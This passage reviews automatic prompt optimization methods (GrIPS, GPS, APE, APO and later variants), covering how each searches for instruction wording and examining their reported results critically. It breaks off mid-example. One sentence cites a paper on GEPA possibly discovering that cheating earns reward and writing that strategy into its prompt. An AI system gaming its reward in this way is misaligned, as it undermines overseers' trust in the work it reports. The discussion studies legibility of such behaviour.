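# Editing versus generating instructions in automatic prompt optimization: GrIPS, GPS, APE and APO

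## What automatic prompt optimization does and how the four methods differ

Automatic prompt optimization uses a program to find the instruction wording that helps a language model do a task best, changing only the instruction and not the model. *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou et al., 2025) points to gaps in performance between prompts that mean nearly the same thing. Most people deal with this by trial and error, and *GFlowPO* (Cho, Kim et al., 2026) still describes everyday prompt writing as manual and laborious.

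Four early methods search for better prompts in different ways. Gradient-free Instructional Prompt Search (GrIPS), described by Prasad, Hase and colleagues in *GRIPS* (2022), changes an instruction phrase by phrase according to fixed rules. Genetic Prompt Search (GPS), introduced by Xu, Chen and colleagues in *GPS* (2022), makes new prompts by translating or rewording old ones. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), from *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) by Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, has a model write instructions from examples of the task. APO, from *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) by Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, has a model describe why a prompt failed on certain examples (called written feedback below) and then rewrite the prompt to fix the fault.

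### The parts of a prompt

One task in the GrIPS experiments is to decide whether a tweet is positive or negative. For each tweet, the model receives a text called the prompt, which includes an instruction describing the task. The original instruction here is to "classify given tweet text into two categories", positive and negative. A few solved examples, which are tweets with their correct labels, may follow, and the tweet to be labeled comes last. Pryzant and colleagues structured their prompts similarly, with headed blocks for the task, the output format, two solved examples and the text to judge. Their search left the two examples unchanged and worked on the other parts.

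The model that answers the prompt is the target model. A search usually begins from a seed prompt, a first version written by a person, and each new wording it tries is a candidate. The search compares candidates by testing them on labeled examples, such as tweets. These examples make up the score set, which the papers also call a development or validation set. It is small, with 100 examples per task by default in GrIPS and 32 in GPS. A separate test set, which the search does not use, is for evaluating the final prompt. If a language model writes the candidates, it is called the proposal model. It can be the same model as the target, and Zhou and colleagues emphasize that a single language model can carry out their whole search.

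### Why the search runs over text

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which calculates how to change each of the network's adjustable numbers, or parameters, to reduce the error, and then changes them slightly in that direction. The same method can improve a prompt, but it requires access to the inside of the model. In 2022 some of the strongest models, including GPT-3, were available only through a programming interface that took in text and returned text. Prasad and colleagues noted that even users who fine-tuned GPT-3 on their own data had no access to its parameters or gradients. They added that calculating gradients for a large model can take too much computing power even when its weights are open.

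Gradients also tend to lead away from readable text. They most naturally produce a soft prompt, a series of number vectors that takes the place of words but need not correspond to any, whereas a hard prompt is ordinary text. Gradients can also be used to choose real words, as in AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, but Xu and colleagues called the results uninterpretable. Black-Box Tuning adjusts vectors without gradients, so it does not work with an interface that accepts only text. GrIPS, GPS, APE and APO all produce hard prompts without gradients, so in principle they need only a text interface. In practice, some of their scoring options also need the probability that the target model gives to the right answer. Pryzant and colleagues avoided such scores, partly because the interfaces to ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not report probabilities at the time.

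Researchers also optimize prompts for models whose parameters they can tune. Xu and colleagues did this with T0, and tuned its parameters for comparison. They argued that GPS is easier to deploy because one unchanged model can serve many tasks, with no need to store a set of tuned vectors for each.

### The objective and the shared loop

Zhou and colleagues state the aim as an optimization problem. Let ρ be an instruction, Q an input (a tweet) and A its correct answer (the label). Let f(ρ, Q, A) be a score for how well the target model does on Q when ρ stands in front of it. The best instruction is then

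$$\rho^{*} = \arg\max_{\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(Q,A)}\left[ f(\rho, Q, A) \right]$$

The goal is to find, among all possible instructions, the one with the highest expected score over the pairs of inputs and answers that the task can produce. In the simplest case, f is 1 if the model's answer equals A and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is the probability of a correct answer. This probability is unknown, so the search estimates it on labelled examples. If the model labels 71 of 100 tweets correctly with an instruction, that instruction scores 0.71.

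Ramnath et al. and Cho et al. state the same objective in different notation, so it has lasted. It only loosely describes two of the four methods, though. GrIPS adds a bonus to accuracy when predictions are spread over the possible labels, and APO uses F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses. In both methods, the search maximises a score that can only be computed on a whole batch of answers, rather than an average of scores for single examples.

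No program can try every instruction. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads, there are about 10^94 strings of twenty tokens. All four methods therefore settle for a good instruction, which they look for with a loop of five steps:

1. Start with one or more prompts.
2. Propose new candidates.
3. Score the candidates by running the target model on labelled examples.
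4. Keep the best.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the score stops improving or the planned rounds run out.

Ramnath and colleagues describe the whole field with this kind of loop, as does *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

Prasad and colleagues took their starting prompts from Natural Instructions, a collection of tasks with written descriptions, and Xu and colleagues used the existing handwritten prompts for T0. Pryzant and colleagues asked machine learning engineers to write a description in one quick pass, because they thought people could easily supply a rough first draft.

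Scoring candidate prompts takes up much of the computation, which is usually measured in model calls. A model call is one run of a model on one input. By default, GrIPS proposes five candidates per round and tries each on 100 examples, which takes 500 calls. APO reduces the number of calls with a bandit rule, a procedure that allocates more of them to promising candidates.

APE follows the loop less closely than the other three methods. In its standard form it needs no seed prompt, because the proposal model writes the first candidates from solved examples. It also normally proposes only one batch of candidates, then scores them and discards the weaker ones. When Zhou and colleagues tried further rounds of proposals, the candidates improved as a group, but the best one tended to stay the same. They left the extra rounds off by default.

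### Two questions that separate the methods

The methods differ most in how they propose new prompts. Some use fixed rules to write the new text, and others use a language model. They work from the current prompt, solved examples of the task, or the current prompt together with the cases where it failed.

| Method | Date | Authors | What writes the new text | What the writer works from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
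| GrIPS | March 2022 | Prasad and colleagues | Fixed rules, with a paraphrase model for one operation | The current prompt |
| GPS | October 2022 | Xu and colleagues | A translation or language model | The current prompt |
| APE | November 2022 | Zhou and colleagues | A language model | Solved examples of the task |
| APO | May 2023 | Pryzant and colleagues | A language model | The current prompt and its errors |

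The last column shows how each method uses the labelled examples. GrIPS and GPS use them only to score candidates and keep the best ones. No tweet is given to the edit rules or the translation model, so a candidate that explains the task better does so by chance. APE and APO also use the examples to write candidates, which can therefore include information about the task that no earlier prompt contained. Prasad and colleagues list as a limitation of GrIPS that its edits cannot add substantially new information. The difference probably matters most when the seed prompt is vague or omits a rule that the labels follow, and little when the seed prompt is complete but clumsily worded.

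Cui and colleagues instead sort the methods by how many existing prompts they need to propose a new one. APE needs none. Back-translation (GPS), adding or removing phrases (GrIPS), and rewriting from feedback (APO) each need one, so this grouping doesn't distinguish rewording a prompt from correcting it. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) comes closer to that distinction by separating methods guided only by a numerical score, such as APE, from methods that also use descriptions of what went wrong, such as APO.

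A simpler and very common division is between edit-based and generative methods. *APEX* (2026), for instance, cites GrIPS for "edit-based heuristics" and APE for candidates that a language model generates. This division works as shorthand, but the methods don't fit it exactly. One of the four operations in GrIPS replaces a phrase with the output of a neural paraphrase model built on PEGASUS, so a language model has generated some of the new words in a GrIPS candidate. APO starts from an existing prompt, and Pryzant and colleagues describe the process as editing, but they don't limit the size of the edit, so the model can replace the whole text. APO also has a model paraphrase the rewritten prompts, using a request taken from APE. APE's place in the table also changes when its optional extra rounds are on, because the model then varies the best current instructions, much as GPS does.

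### Names and abbreviations

Papers from 2026 still use three of the four methods as baselines for judging new ones. *RPS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adapted GrIPS to dialogues about legal cases, and Cho and colleagues ran APE and APO on text classification. *BayesPO* (2026) starts its search from reproduced APE prompts on 24 tasks. Some of the newest work uses later methods as baselines instead. *RLPE* (2026), for example, compares with GEPA and TextGrad, which are both built on written feedback.

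Method names in this literature can be confusing, and APO is the most confusing. Ramnath and colleagues use the abbreviation for the entire field, as does *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026). *APEX* and Dziuba, Kuchta and colleagues (2026), in *TATRA*, use it only for the 2023 method by Pryzant and colleagues. Pryzant and colleagues introduce their method as APO, but by the conclusion of the final version they call it ProTeGi, for Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients. A "textual gradient" is their term for written feedback and involves no calculus. *PromptFlow* (2025) uses APO as the label and ProTeGi in the description beside it, while Cho and colleagues and *Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2026) list the baseline as ProTeGi. Here APO refers only to the 2023 method, and the field's name is written in full.

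The abbreviations APE and GPS also have more than one meaning. Dziuba and colleagues use APE for both the method of Zhou and colleagues and automated prompt engineering in general. Their GPS baseline is the General Per-Sample Prompter, which Batorski and Swoboda presented in *GPS* (2025). It adapts the prompt to each input and is unrelated to genetic search.

The APO experiments also use different names for their baselines. Pryzant and colleagues label APE's repeated search "MC", for Monte Carlo, and phrase edits of the GrIPS kind "RL", for reinforcement learning. But GrIPS edits at random and keeps what scores best, without any reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues list this lack of reinforcement learning as one of its shortcomings.

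## GrIPS: deleting, swapping, paraphrasing and restoring phrases

GrIPS improves an instruction by making small random changes to it and keeping a change when the score goes up.

### How the search works

GrIPS first splits the instruction into phrases using a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. Prasad and colleagues chose to edit phrases rather than single words or whole sentences because phrases worked best in their early tests. They think this is because a phrase edit keeps the general structure of the instruction but still changes enough to matter.

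In each round, the search makes five candidates from the current instruction, or base. Each candidate differs from the base by one edit, which the program picks at random from four operations:

- Delete removes every occurrence of a phrase and stores the phrase for later.
- Swap exchanges two phrases wherever they occur.
- Paraphrase replaces every occurrence of a phrase with a new wording from the PEGASUS-based model.
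- Add takes a phrase that the search deleted in an earlier round and puts it back at a random boundary between phrases.

The program then scores the five candidates. If the best one scores higher than the base, it becomes the new base. If not, the next round tries five more edits on the old one. The search stops after ten rounds, or earlier after two rounds in a row without improvement, though the published pseudo-code waits for a third. With 100 examples in the score set, ten full rounds take 5,000 model calls.

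The table below illustrates two rounds of the search on a short instruction, using invented scores. The starting instruction, "Read the review carefully. Decide whether the writer liked the film", scores 61.0.

| Round | Edit | Candidate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete "carefully" | Read the review. Decide whether the writer liked the film. | **64.0** |
| 1 | Delete "Decide" | Read the review carefully. Whether the writer liked the film. | 60.0 |
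| 1 | Swap "Read the review" and "Decide" | Decide carefully. Read the review whether the writer liked the film. | 59.0 |
| 1 | Swap "carefully" and the "whether" phrase | Read the review whether the writer liked the film. Decide carefully. | 58.5 |
| 1 | Paraphrase the "whether" phrase | Read the review carefully. Decide if the author enjoyed the movie. | 62.5 |
| 2 | Add "carefully" after "Decide" | Read the review. Decide carefully whether the writer liked the film. | **66.0** |
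| 2 | Add "carefully" at the start | Carefully read the review. Decide whether the writer liked the film. | 63.0 |
| 2 | Delete "Read the review" | Decide whether the writer liked the film. | 62.0 |
| 2 | Swap "Read the review" and "Decide" | Decide. Read the review whether the writer liked the film. | 57.0 |
| 2 | Paraphrase "Read the review" | Look at the review. Decide whether the writer liked the film. | 63.5 |

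No candidate in round 1 uses the add operation, because the search has not deleted anything yet. After two rounds and 1,000 model calls, the search has changed the instruction only by moving one word.

This search is greedy. It follows only the best candidate, so it can get stuck at an instruction that no single edit improves, even if two edits together would. Prasad and colleagues tried two remedies. A beam search that carried five candidates into each round raised GPT-2 XL's score from 53.68% to 56.50%, with about five times as many model calls. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate in the hope of finding a better one later, scored 57.46% on InstructGPT babbage, about the same as the greedy search's 57.79%.

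More recent work gives a stronger reason to distrust greedy search. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) improved prompts made of solved examples by deleting tokens. When they repeated a greedy search on Llama 3 8B with the deletions in random order, the runs ended at different prompts with very different accuracy. An evolutionary search, which keeps a population of prompts, did better. Their greedy searches went through a prompt token by token until no deletion helped, so they had many more chances than ten rounds of GrIPS to accept an edit that led to a worse final prompt.

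### A score that rewards varied answers

GrIPS does not rank candidates by accuracy alone. Its score is

$$\text{score} = \text{BalancedAccuracy} + 10\,H, \qquad H = -\sum_{y} p_y \ln p_y$$

Balanced accuracy, which ranges from 0 to 100, is the average of the model's accuracy on each label. If 95 of 100 correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 95 but a balanced accuracy of 50, because it gets every "no" wrong. In the second term, *p<sub>y</sub>* is the share of examples that the model labels *y*, and *H* is the entropy of these shares. With two labels, entropy is zero when the model always gives the same answer and highest when it gives each answer half the time.

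If the model gives one label to 90% of the examples and the other to 10%, the entropy is 0.325 and the bonus is 3.3 points. An even split has an entropy of 0.693 and gives a bonus of 6.9 points. A candidate with an even split can therefore be up to 3.6 points less accurate than one with a 90/10 split and still score higher.

Suppose the score set has 50 positive and 50 negative tweets. With candidate A, the model answers "positive" 90 times. It classifies all 50 positive tweets correctly but only 10 of the negative ones, so A's balanced accuracy is 60 and its score is 63.3. With candidate B, the model gives each answer 50 times and classifies 29 tweets of each kind correctly. B's balanced accuracy is only 58, but its score is 64.9, so the search ranks B higher.

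Prasad and colleagues added the bonus to separate candidates with similar accuracy and to steer the search away from instructions that make the model repeat one label. Without it, GPT-2 XL's accuracy after the search was 1.48 points lower. They also tried replacing balanced accuracy with a measure based on the probabilities the model gives to the labels, which detects small improvements that do not yet change any answer. The change raised accuracy by 1.4 points, but the search ran longer and cost about one and a half times as much.

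### Results on eight tasks

The main experiment covered eight two-label classification tasks from Natural Instructions, including judging the sentiment of tweets, spotting badly formed questions and choosing the less toxic of two texts. The target models were GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and InstructGPT babbage and curie, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Curie is larger than babbage, with an estimated 6.7 billion parameters. Prasad and colleagues ran each search three times and tested the resulting instructions on 300 examples per task.

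| | Before search (%) | After search (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 49.54 | 58.90 | 9.36 |
| InstructGPT babbage | 55.80 | 60.09 | 4.29 |
| InstructGPT curie | 63.71 | 66.07 | 2.36 |
| Always giving the commonest label | 59.83 | – | – |

All three gains are statistically significant, but they are less impressive when compared with the baseline in the last row, which ignores the input and always gives the most common label. That baseline scores 59.83%. After the search, GPT-2 XL is still below it, and babbage is only 0.26 points above it. The baseline scores so high because in four of the tasks more than 90% of the available examples have the same label, and there were too few examples of the rare label to balance the test sets. The comparison also puts GrIPS at some disadvantage, because its search score favors predictions spread evenly across the labels, while the test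 measures only accuracy.

GPT-2 XL started at about chance accuracy, so its large gain does not mean it came to understand the tasks. OPT, BLOOM, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which had no special training in following instructions, all began below 50% and also made large gains, of between 5 and 8 points. FLAN-T5 began at 71.25% and gained 3.08 points, although its training had included Natural Instructions.

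The gain also varied with how sensitive a model was to wording. Prasad and colleagues measured this sensitivity as the spread of the candidates' scores in the first round. Across the eight tasks, the correlation between this spread and the final gain was 0.94 for GPT-2 XL and 0.75 for babbage. For curie it was 0.51, which is not significant with so few tasks. They recommend checking the spread before running a full search.

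GrIPS uses only 100 test examples per task for most of its other comparisons, to save money. On these smaller test sets, GPT-2 XL gained 5.30 points instead of 9.36, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence. Removing the delete operation lowered the score by 2.56 points, removing add by 1.26, paraphrase by 1.14 and swap by 1.01. The figure for delete probably overstates that operation's own contribution, because without deletions the add operation has nothing to restore.

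The smaller test sets also provide a comparison with other ways of adapting GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Accuracy of GPT-2 XL (%) |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 48.38 |
| Manual rewriting, better of two versions | 48.12 |
| Prefix-tuning | 53.29 |
| GrIPS, greedy | 53.68 |
| Adapters | 55.08 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 55.88 |
| Search for the best solved examples | 56.00 |
| GrIPS, beam search | 56.50 |

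Three of the paper's authors spent about five hours rewriting the instructions by hand, following published guidelines such as removing abstract details and turning "do not" into "do". Greedy GrIPS beat their versions by 5.56 points on GPT-2 XL, 2.29 on babbage and 1.50 on curie. The manual rewrites were a weak baseline, however, because they were hardly better than the original instructions on any model. The three also settled their wording by discussion, while GrIPS could test every change on labeled examples. A person who tested a few versions in the same way might have done better.

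Three of the methods in the table need gradients. Fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's parameters, adapters are small trainable layers inside it, and prefix-tuning learns a series of vectors to place before the input. GrIPS with beam search beat all three, but each had only 80 training examples and 20 validation examples per task, and received only the inputs, without an instruction. The result is good evidence that editing can compete when labeled data is scarce, but little evidence about what happens when there is more.

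With the same number of model calls, searching for solved examples to put in the prompt worked better than greedy GrIPS on GPT-2 XL but worse on both InstructGPT models, by about 1.6 points. This fits their training, since only the InstructGPT models were trained to follow instructions. GPT-2 XL scored higher with an instruction that only listed the labels than with one that described the task (51.87% against 48.38%), while curie scored lower without the description (53.75% against 57.25%).

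### Instructions that no longer make sense

Some instructions that GrIPS found are hard to understand. In Task 195, the tweet task from the previous section, the original instruction names the two categories, positive and negative. After the search, the instruction for GPT-2 XL was "In this task, you are given a text from tweets . There." The one for curie ended with "In this task" instead of "There". Neither mentions sentiment or the labels, but both scored higher than the original.

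This is partly because the program chose the label with the higher probability as the next piece of text, so the model could not give an invalid answer even if the instruction left the labels out. The words "positive" and "negative" may also have been enough of a clue to the task.

In Task 021, the model must answer "yes" if a question has no grammatical or logical errors and "no" otherwise. For GPT-2 XL, the search replaced "A question" with "should be indicated as 'no'" in two later sentences, so that one began "should be indicated as 'no' is grammatically correct if". If the edited sentence means anything, it reverses the original rule, yet accuracy still rose. For Curie, the edited instruction was clumsy but kept its meaning, with "grammatical or logical errors" shortened to "errors".

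In Task 137, the model must choose the less toxic of two continuations of a text. The original instruction defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable statement that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. GrIPS deleted this whole definition when it searched for a better instruction for curie.

This last edit matters most for people who check prompts by reading them, because the final instruction reads well and gives no sign that a definition is missing. If a company had written that definition to match its own rules on toxic content, the model would now be using whatever meaning of "toxic" it had picked up in training. This would show up in the score only if the score set contained enough cases where the two meanings lead to different answers. Anyone who compared the final instruction with the seed prompt would see immediately that the definition was gone.

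On Task 021, by contrast, a careful reader would reject the garbled instruction and so lose some accuracy on GPT-2 XL. Prasad and colleagues argued that readable prompts let people assess which words trigger a model's behavior, but their own results show that readable words can still mislead people about why a prompt works.

There is more reason to read prompts when a language model writes them. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* argues this about GEPA, which has a language model improve a system prompt to earn more reward. If GEPA discovers that cheating earns reward, it has to put the strategy into the prompt, and the authors expect it to do so in plain English. GrIPS doesn't write out a strategy. It keeps any wording that scores well, and the text may not show why the score is higher.

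Strange prompts can also help newer models. Wang and colleagues found that deleting tokens from solved examples until they became what they call "gibberish" raised accuracy on a range of newer models and tasks. They also shortened a well-known request to reason step by step, which APE had found, to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", and this raised InstructGPT's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 81.5% to 86.7%.

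### What editing cannot reach

GrIPS cannot add substantially new information to a prompt. If a seed prompt for labeling tweets does not explain how to handle sarcasm, it will still lack that rule after any number of rounds. The search is more useful for removing text that hurts the model's performance, and 68.5% of the instructions it found were shorter than the originals.

Prasad and colleagues saw a more capable add operation as a challenge for future work. They also expected models that understand instructions better to gain less from this kind of search. Two later methods keep most of GrIPS's edit operations and give some idea of what these can achieve.

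### SPRIG: adding sentences from a stock

*SPRIG* (Zhang, Ergen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar edits to improve system prompts, the general instructions that come before any particular task. It edits whole sentences instead of phrases, and can delete a sentence, swap two, or reword one with the same paraphrase model as GrIPS. Unlike GrIPS, it adds text from a stock of 300 sentences, most of them taken from earlier research on prompting and the rest written by GPT-4 or the researchers. They include roles ("You are a mathematician"), appeals to emotion and requests to reason step by step. SPRIG can therefore add something new to a prompt, but only from this stock.

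The search runs for ten steps and keeps the ten best prompts at each one. It goes through every possible edit, whereas GrIPS samples a few at random, so each step has tens of thousands of candidates. To reduce that number, it only adds the 60 sentences that look most promising, either because they have raised scores before or because they have rarely been tried. It scores each candidate on ten questions from each of 42 benchmarks.

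Zhang and colleagues tested SPRIG on three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and reported an improvement of about 10% over having no system prompt. In a later version of the paper, the models averaged 52.3 without a system prompt, 59.7 with the single sentence "Let's think step by step", and 62.9 with SPRIG's prompts. That sentence alone, which required no search, gave about 70% of SPRIG's improvement. APO, which optimized a separate prompt for each task, averaged 65.4, and the two methods together averaged 67.1.

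In the original version, a full SPRIG search took about 60 hours on four GPUs for each model. APO needed about ten minutes per task on the same hardware, or roughly eight hours for 50 tasks, but SPRIG's prompt can be reused for new tasks. The prompt also transferred well to other models of similar size, though it brought no significant gain on larger models from the same families.

Because SPRIG works with complete sentences, its prompts are grammatical, but they can be odd. The best one for Llama 3.1 8B included "You are an error-free and error-tolerant assistant" alongside four similar descriptions. The one for Mistral Nemo included "You're in a dystopia where no AI is left alive". A reader can understand every sentence without knowing which ones help. Descriptions of the assistant's good qualities made up almost half of the stock of sentences, but the search picked them less often than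 chance would predict.

The later version of SPRIG relies more on generated text. A language model expands the stock to 1,000 sentences in each of nine categories, and GPT-4o can write new sentences during the search. The best prompts from this version consist almost entirely of advice on reasoning step by step, such as "Decompose the question into smaller, logical steps to find the solution".

### Grammar-guided search: evolving sequences of edits

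Hazman, Pham and colleagues (2025) optimize long, detailed prompts for small models in *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation*. They divide a prompt into six sections, including the task, the output format and the solved examples, and search for a good sequence of edits to each. A formal grammar, a set of rules for building valid programs, determines which edits the search can combine and where it can apply them.

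The edits include the four GrIPS operations, with a language model now doing the paraphrasing. The search can also duplicate or summarize text, replace words with synonyms, and remove very common words such as "the". Most edits can apply to a word, a phrase or a sentence. The search evolves a population of 50 edit programs over 20 generations, testing each on 20 training examples that change with every generation. A second stage varies the positions of the best program's edits one at a time, and a small predictive model picks 50 of these variants to test.

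Hazman and colleagues tested the method with three models on four tasks: medical questions, hate speech and two kinds of financial questions. Evolution alone improved on the handwritten prompt in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the full method did so in 11, once by only 0.1 points. They report an average relative gain of 56%, but low starting scores can greatly inflate such percentages. On one financial task, Llama 3 8B went from 10.9 to 34.6, a gain of 218%.

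In absolute terms, the average gain was 29.5 points for Llama 3 8B, 13.3 for Llama 3.2 3B and zero for Gemma 2 9B, where a loss of 7.4 points on one task cancelled small gains on the other three. Llama 3 8B had the lowest starting score of the three models on every task, and Gemma 2 9B had the highest. On hate speech, which has only two labels, Llama 3 8B started at 39.1%, worse than guessing, so many of its answers were probably in the wrong format. GrIPS also produced the largest gains for the models that handled the original prompt worst.

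Like GrIPS, the method has no operation for adding new information, which can be an advantage with small models. Hazman and colleagues ran the same tests on PromptWizard and OPRO, two methods in which a language model rewrites the prompt, and both often made it worse. PromptWizard copied a question about cheese sales from a training example into the instruction for one financial task. Llama 3.2 3B then tried to answer that question every time, and its score fell from 24.9 to 2.9. OPRO replaced the two labels of the hate speech task with "Positive" and "Negative". Gemma 2 9B had to write out its answers in this test, so it used the wrong labels, and its score fell from 83.0 to zero.

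## GPS: breeding prompts by back-translation, gap-filling and paraphrase

GPS rewords whole prompts instead of editing them phrase by phrase, and it works on a group of prompts. The "Genetic" in its full name refers to genetic algorithms, which improve a population of solutions over many generations by creating new solutions from the best ones.

### How the search works

The first generation consists of all the handwritten prompts available for a task. In each round, the program does three things:

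1. It scores every prompt in the current generation on the score set.
2. It keeps the best K as parents and stores a copy of them.
3. It has a translation or language model reword the parents, which produces the next generation.

After six rounds, the program ranks the stored parents from every generation together and returns the best K. It can therefore return an early or handwritten prompt even if all that prompt's descendants are worse. The program also discards any candidate that repeats an existing prompt or has lost the input placeholder.

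Xu and colleagues set K to the number of handwritten prompts, so all of them become parents in the first round. With a small K, the search could raise the average score just by dropping weak prompts, a misleading result they wanted to avoid. Their choice only partly prevents this, because several variants of the best handwritten prompt can still replace the weak ones in the final group.

Each new prompt in GPS has exactly one parent, so in genetic-algorithm terms GPS uses mutation, which alters one solution, but not crossover, which combines two. If one prompt describes the input well and another lists the possible answers clearly, GPS cannot combine them. The search is closer to GrIPS than its name suggests. Prasad and colleagues also compared GrIPS's edits to mutation, and the beam-search version of GrIPS carries several parents into each round, as GPS does. The two methods differ mainly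 in how they produce new text.

### Three ways to reword a prompt

Back-translation puts a prompt into another language and then back into English. Xu and colleagues used eleven languages, including French, Russian, Arabic and Cantonese, so one parent prompt can have up to eleven children in a round.

Gap-filling uses T5, a language model that can restore missing pieces of text. Xu and colleagues first tried an existing technique that, like APE, writes prompts from labeled examples. T5 receives an input with its correct label and writes the words around them. This worked poorly, which they attributed to not also tuning the target model. They then switched to starting from existing prompts, blanking out random words in the handwritten ones and having T5 fill the gaps.

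For sentence continuation, GPS gives a language model "Write two sentences that mean the same thing", followed by the current prompt as the first sentence, and the model writes the second. Xu and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 XL and with the much larger 11-billion-parameter version of T5. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many different paraphrases.

The table below shows some of the results. The task in HellaSwag is to predict how an everyday scene continues, in WSC to identify what a pronoun refers to, and in CB to judge whether a text supports a statement. The letters X, Y and Z stand for text from the example.

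| Task | Source of the wording | Question in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Handwritten | Then how does it continue? | 34.00 |
| HellaSwag | Back-translation | Then how will it continue? | 34.74 |
| HellaSwag | Continuation, T5 | then what is the most likely thing to happen next? | 47.63 |
| WSC | Handwritten | In the passage above, does the pronoun X refer to Y? | 60.58 |
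| WSC | Continuation, T5 | does the pronoun X refer to the person of Y? | 70.19 |
| CB | Handwritten | Are we justified in saying that Z? | 78.57 |
| CB | Back-translation | Do we have reason to say this Z? | 83.93 |
| CB | Continuation, T5 | If we were justified, would we think that it is the case that … Z? | 83.93 |

Back-translation usually changes only a word or two, while T5 rewrites more freely. On HellaSwag, T5's phrase "most likely" is closer to the task of picking the most plausible ending. On WSC, Xu and colleagues see "the person of" as a hint that helps the model find the answer. T5 generated both phrases without the labeled examples as input.

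Some of these gains amount to very few answers. The CB scores correspond to 44 and 47 correct answers out of 56, and the WSC scores to 63 and 73 out of 104.

### Results on ten tasks

The target model was T0, which had been trained on many tasks with handwritten prompts. Xu and colleagues tested it on ten tasks outside that training. They used 32 labeled examples per task and repeated each search with three different random samples. The table compares the average score of all the handwritten prompts with the average score of all the prompts that GPS returned.

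| Task | What the model must judge | Handwritten (%) | GPS (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | Whether a text supports a statement | 70.12 | 80.12 | +10.00 |
| HellaSwag | How a scene continues | 33.52 | 38.85 | +5.33 |
| COPA | The likelier cause or effect | 90.02 | 93.50 | +3.48 |
| RTE | Whether a text supports a statement | 80.97 | 84.22 | +3.25 |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 61.06 | 63.62 | +2.56 |
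| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense twice | 56.13 | 57.65 | +1.52 |
| ANLI R1 | Whether a text supports a statement | 43.16 | 44.06 | +0.90 |
| Winogrande | What fits an ambiguous reference | 59.70 | 59.59 | −0.11 |
| ANLI R3 | Whether a text supports a statement | 41.87 | 41.51 | −0.36 |
| ANLI R2 | Whether a text supports a statement | 38.68 | 38.10 | −0.58 |
| **Average** | | **57.52** | **60.12** | **+2.60** |

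CB and HellaSwag account for almost 60% of the total gain, and the HellaSwag result is uncertain because its standard deviation across the three samples was 5.54 points, slightly more than the gain. The average handwritten prompt is also a lenient baseline. Someone with 32 labeled examples could use them to pick the best handwritten prompt, which would be harder to beat.

Xu and colleagues also compared GPS with methods that tune parameters. Fine-tuning all of T0 did better than GPS, at 61.73%. Learning a soft prompt with gradients reached 58.56%, and Black-Box Tuning reached 57.82%. GrIPS, which like GPS leaves the model unchanged, scored 58.66%. The tuning methods had to divide the same 32 examples into 16 for training and 16 for validation, so they had very little to learn from. Xu and colleagues expect that tuning might do much better with hundreds or thousands of examples.

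Adding two solved examples to the handwritten prompts lowered the average to 51.28%. Xu and colleagues suspect that these prompts differed too much from the ones T0 was trained on.

### Which proposal step worked best

A separate experiment compared the proposal steps. None of its averages matches the 60.12% in the main results, so they are useful mainly for comparing the steps with one another.

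| Proposal step | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (handwritten prompts) | 57.52 |
| Gap-filling | 57.65 |
| Continuation, GPT-2 XL | 60.01 |
| Back-translation | 60.65 |
| Continuation, T5 | 61.72 |

Given the same request, T5 produced better prompts than GPT-2 XL on all ten tasks. Xu and colleagues conclude that the choice of proposal model is vital and that larger models usually write better prompts. This is plausible, but comparing two models can't separate the effect of size from other causes. For example, T0 was made by further training this T5 model, so it may have worked better with T5's phrasing.

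T5's lead over back-translation comes mostly from HellaSwag, where T5 scored 44.29% and back-translation 36.34%. Across the other nine tasks, the average difference is only 0.3 points. An ordinary translation system did nearly as well as a language model with 11 billion parameters, except on HellaSwag, where a freer rewrite happened to help.

Larger experiments support part of the conclusion about model strength. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary search with 15 different models proposing changes. Two of the eight tasks were prompt optimization. Models that solved the tasks better without search also tended to reach better results with it. But models of nearly equal initial ability sometimes reached very different results, and how often a model improved on the best solution so far explained about twice as much of the variation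 in results as its initial ability did.

Gap-filling barely improved on the handwritten prompts and lost 6.2 points on Winogrande. It isn't clear how much of this was due to T5, because Xu and colleagues ranked the gap-filled candidates by the scores that the target model gave to the right answers, but ranked all other candidates by accuracy.

### Fluent prompts can still drift from the task

Xu and colleagues say their GPS prompts are as fluent as those written by people, and contrast their approach with edit rules that a person has to define. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that GrIPS produces broken sentences. The evidence for the fluency of GPS prompts is a handful of examples, with no ratings from readers. Most of the examples read well, but the T5 prompt for CB is very hard to follow, though grammatical. The one for COPA changes the task from choosing the "most plausible" cause or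 effect to choosing the "most agreeable", yet accuracy rose from 93% to 96%.

So a fluent paraphrase can change the task without looking damaged. Like the edits in GrIPS, it can't add facts about the task that are in neither the parent prompt nor the proposal model. T5's additions on HellaSwag and WSC were general hints that a language model could produce by chance, but it is much less likely to produce a rule specific to one dataset this way.

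### EvoPrompt: adding crossover

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, added the missing half of the genetic algorithm. They had GPT-3.5 combine two parent prompts and then mutate the result. An invented example shows the two steps:

- **Parent 1:** Read the review and decide whether the writer liked the film.
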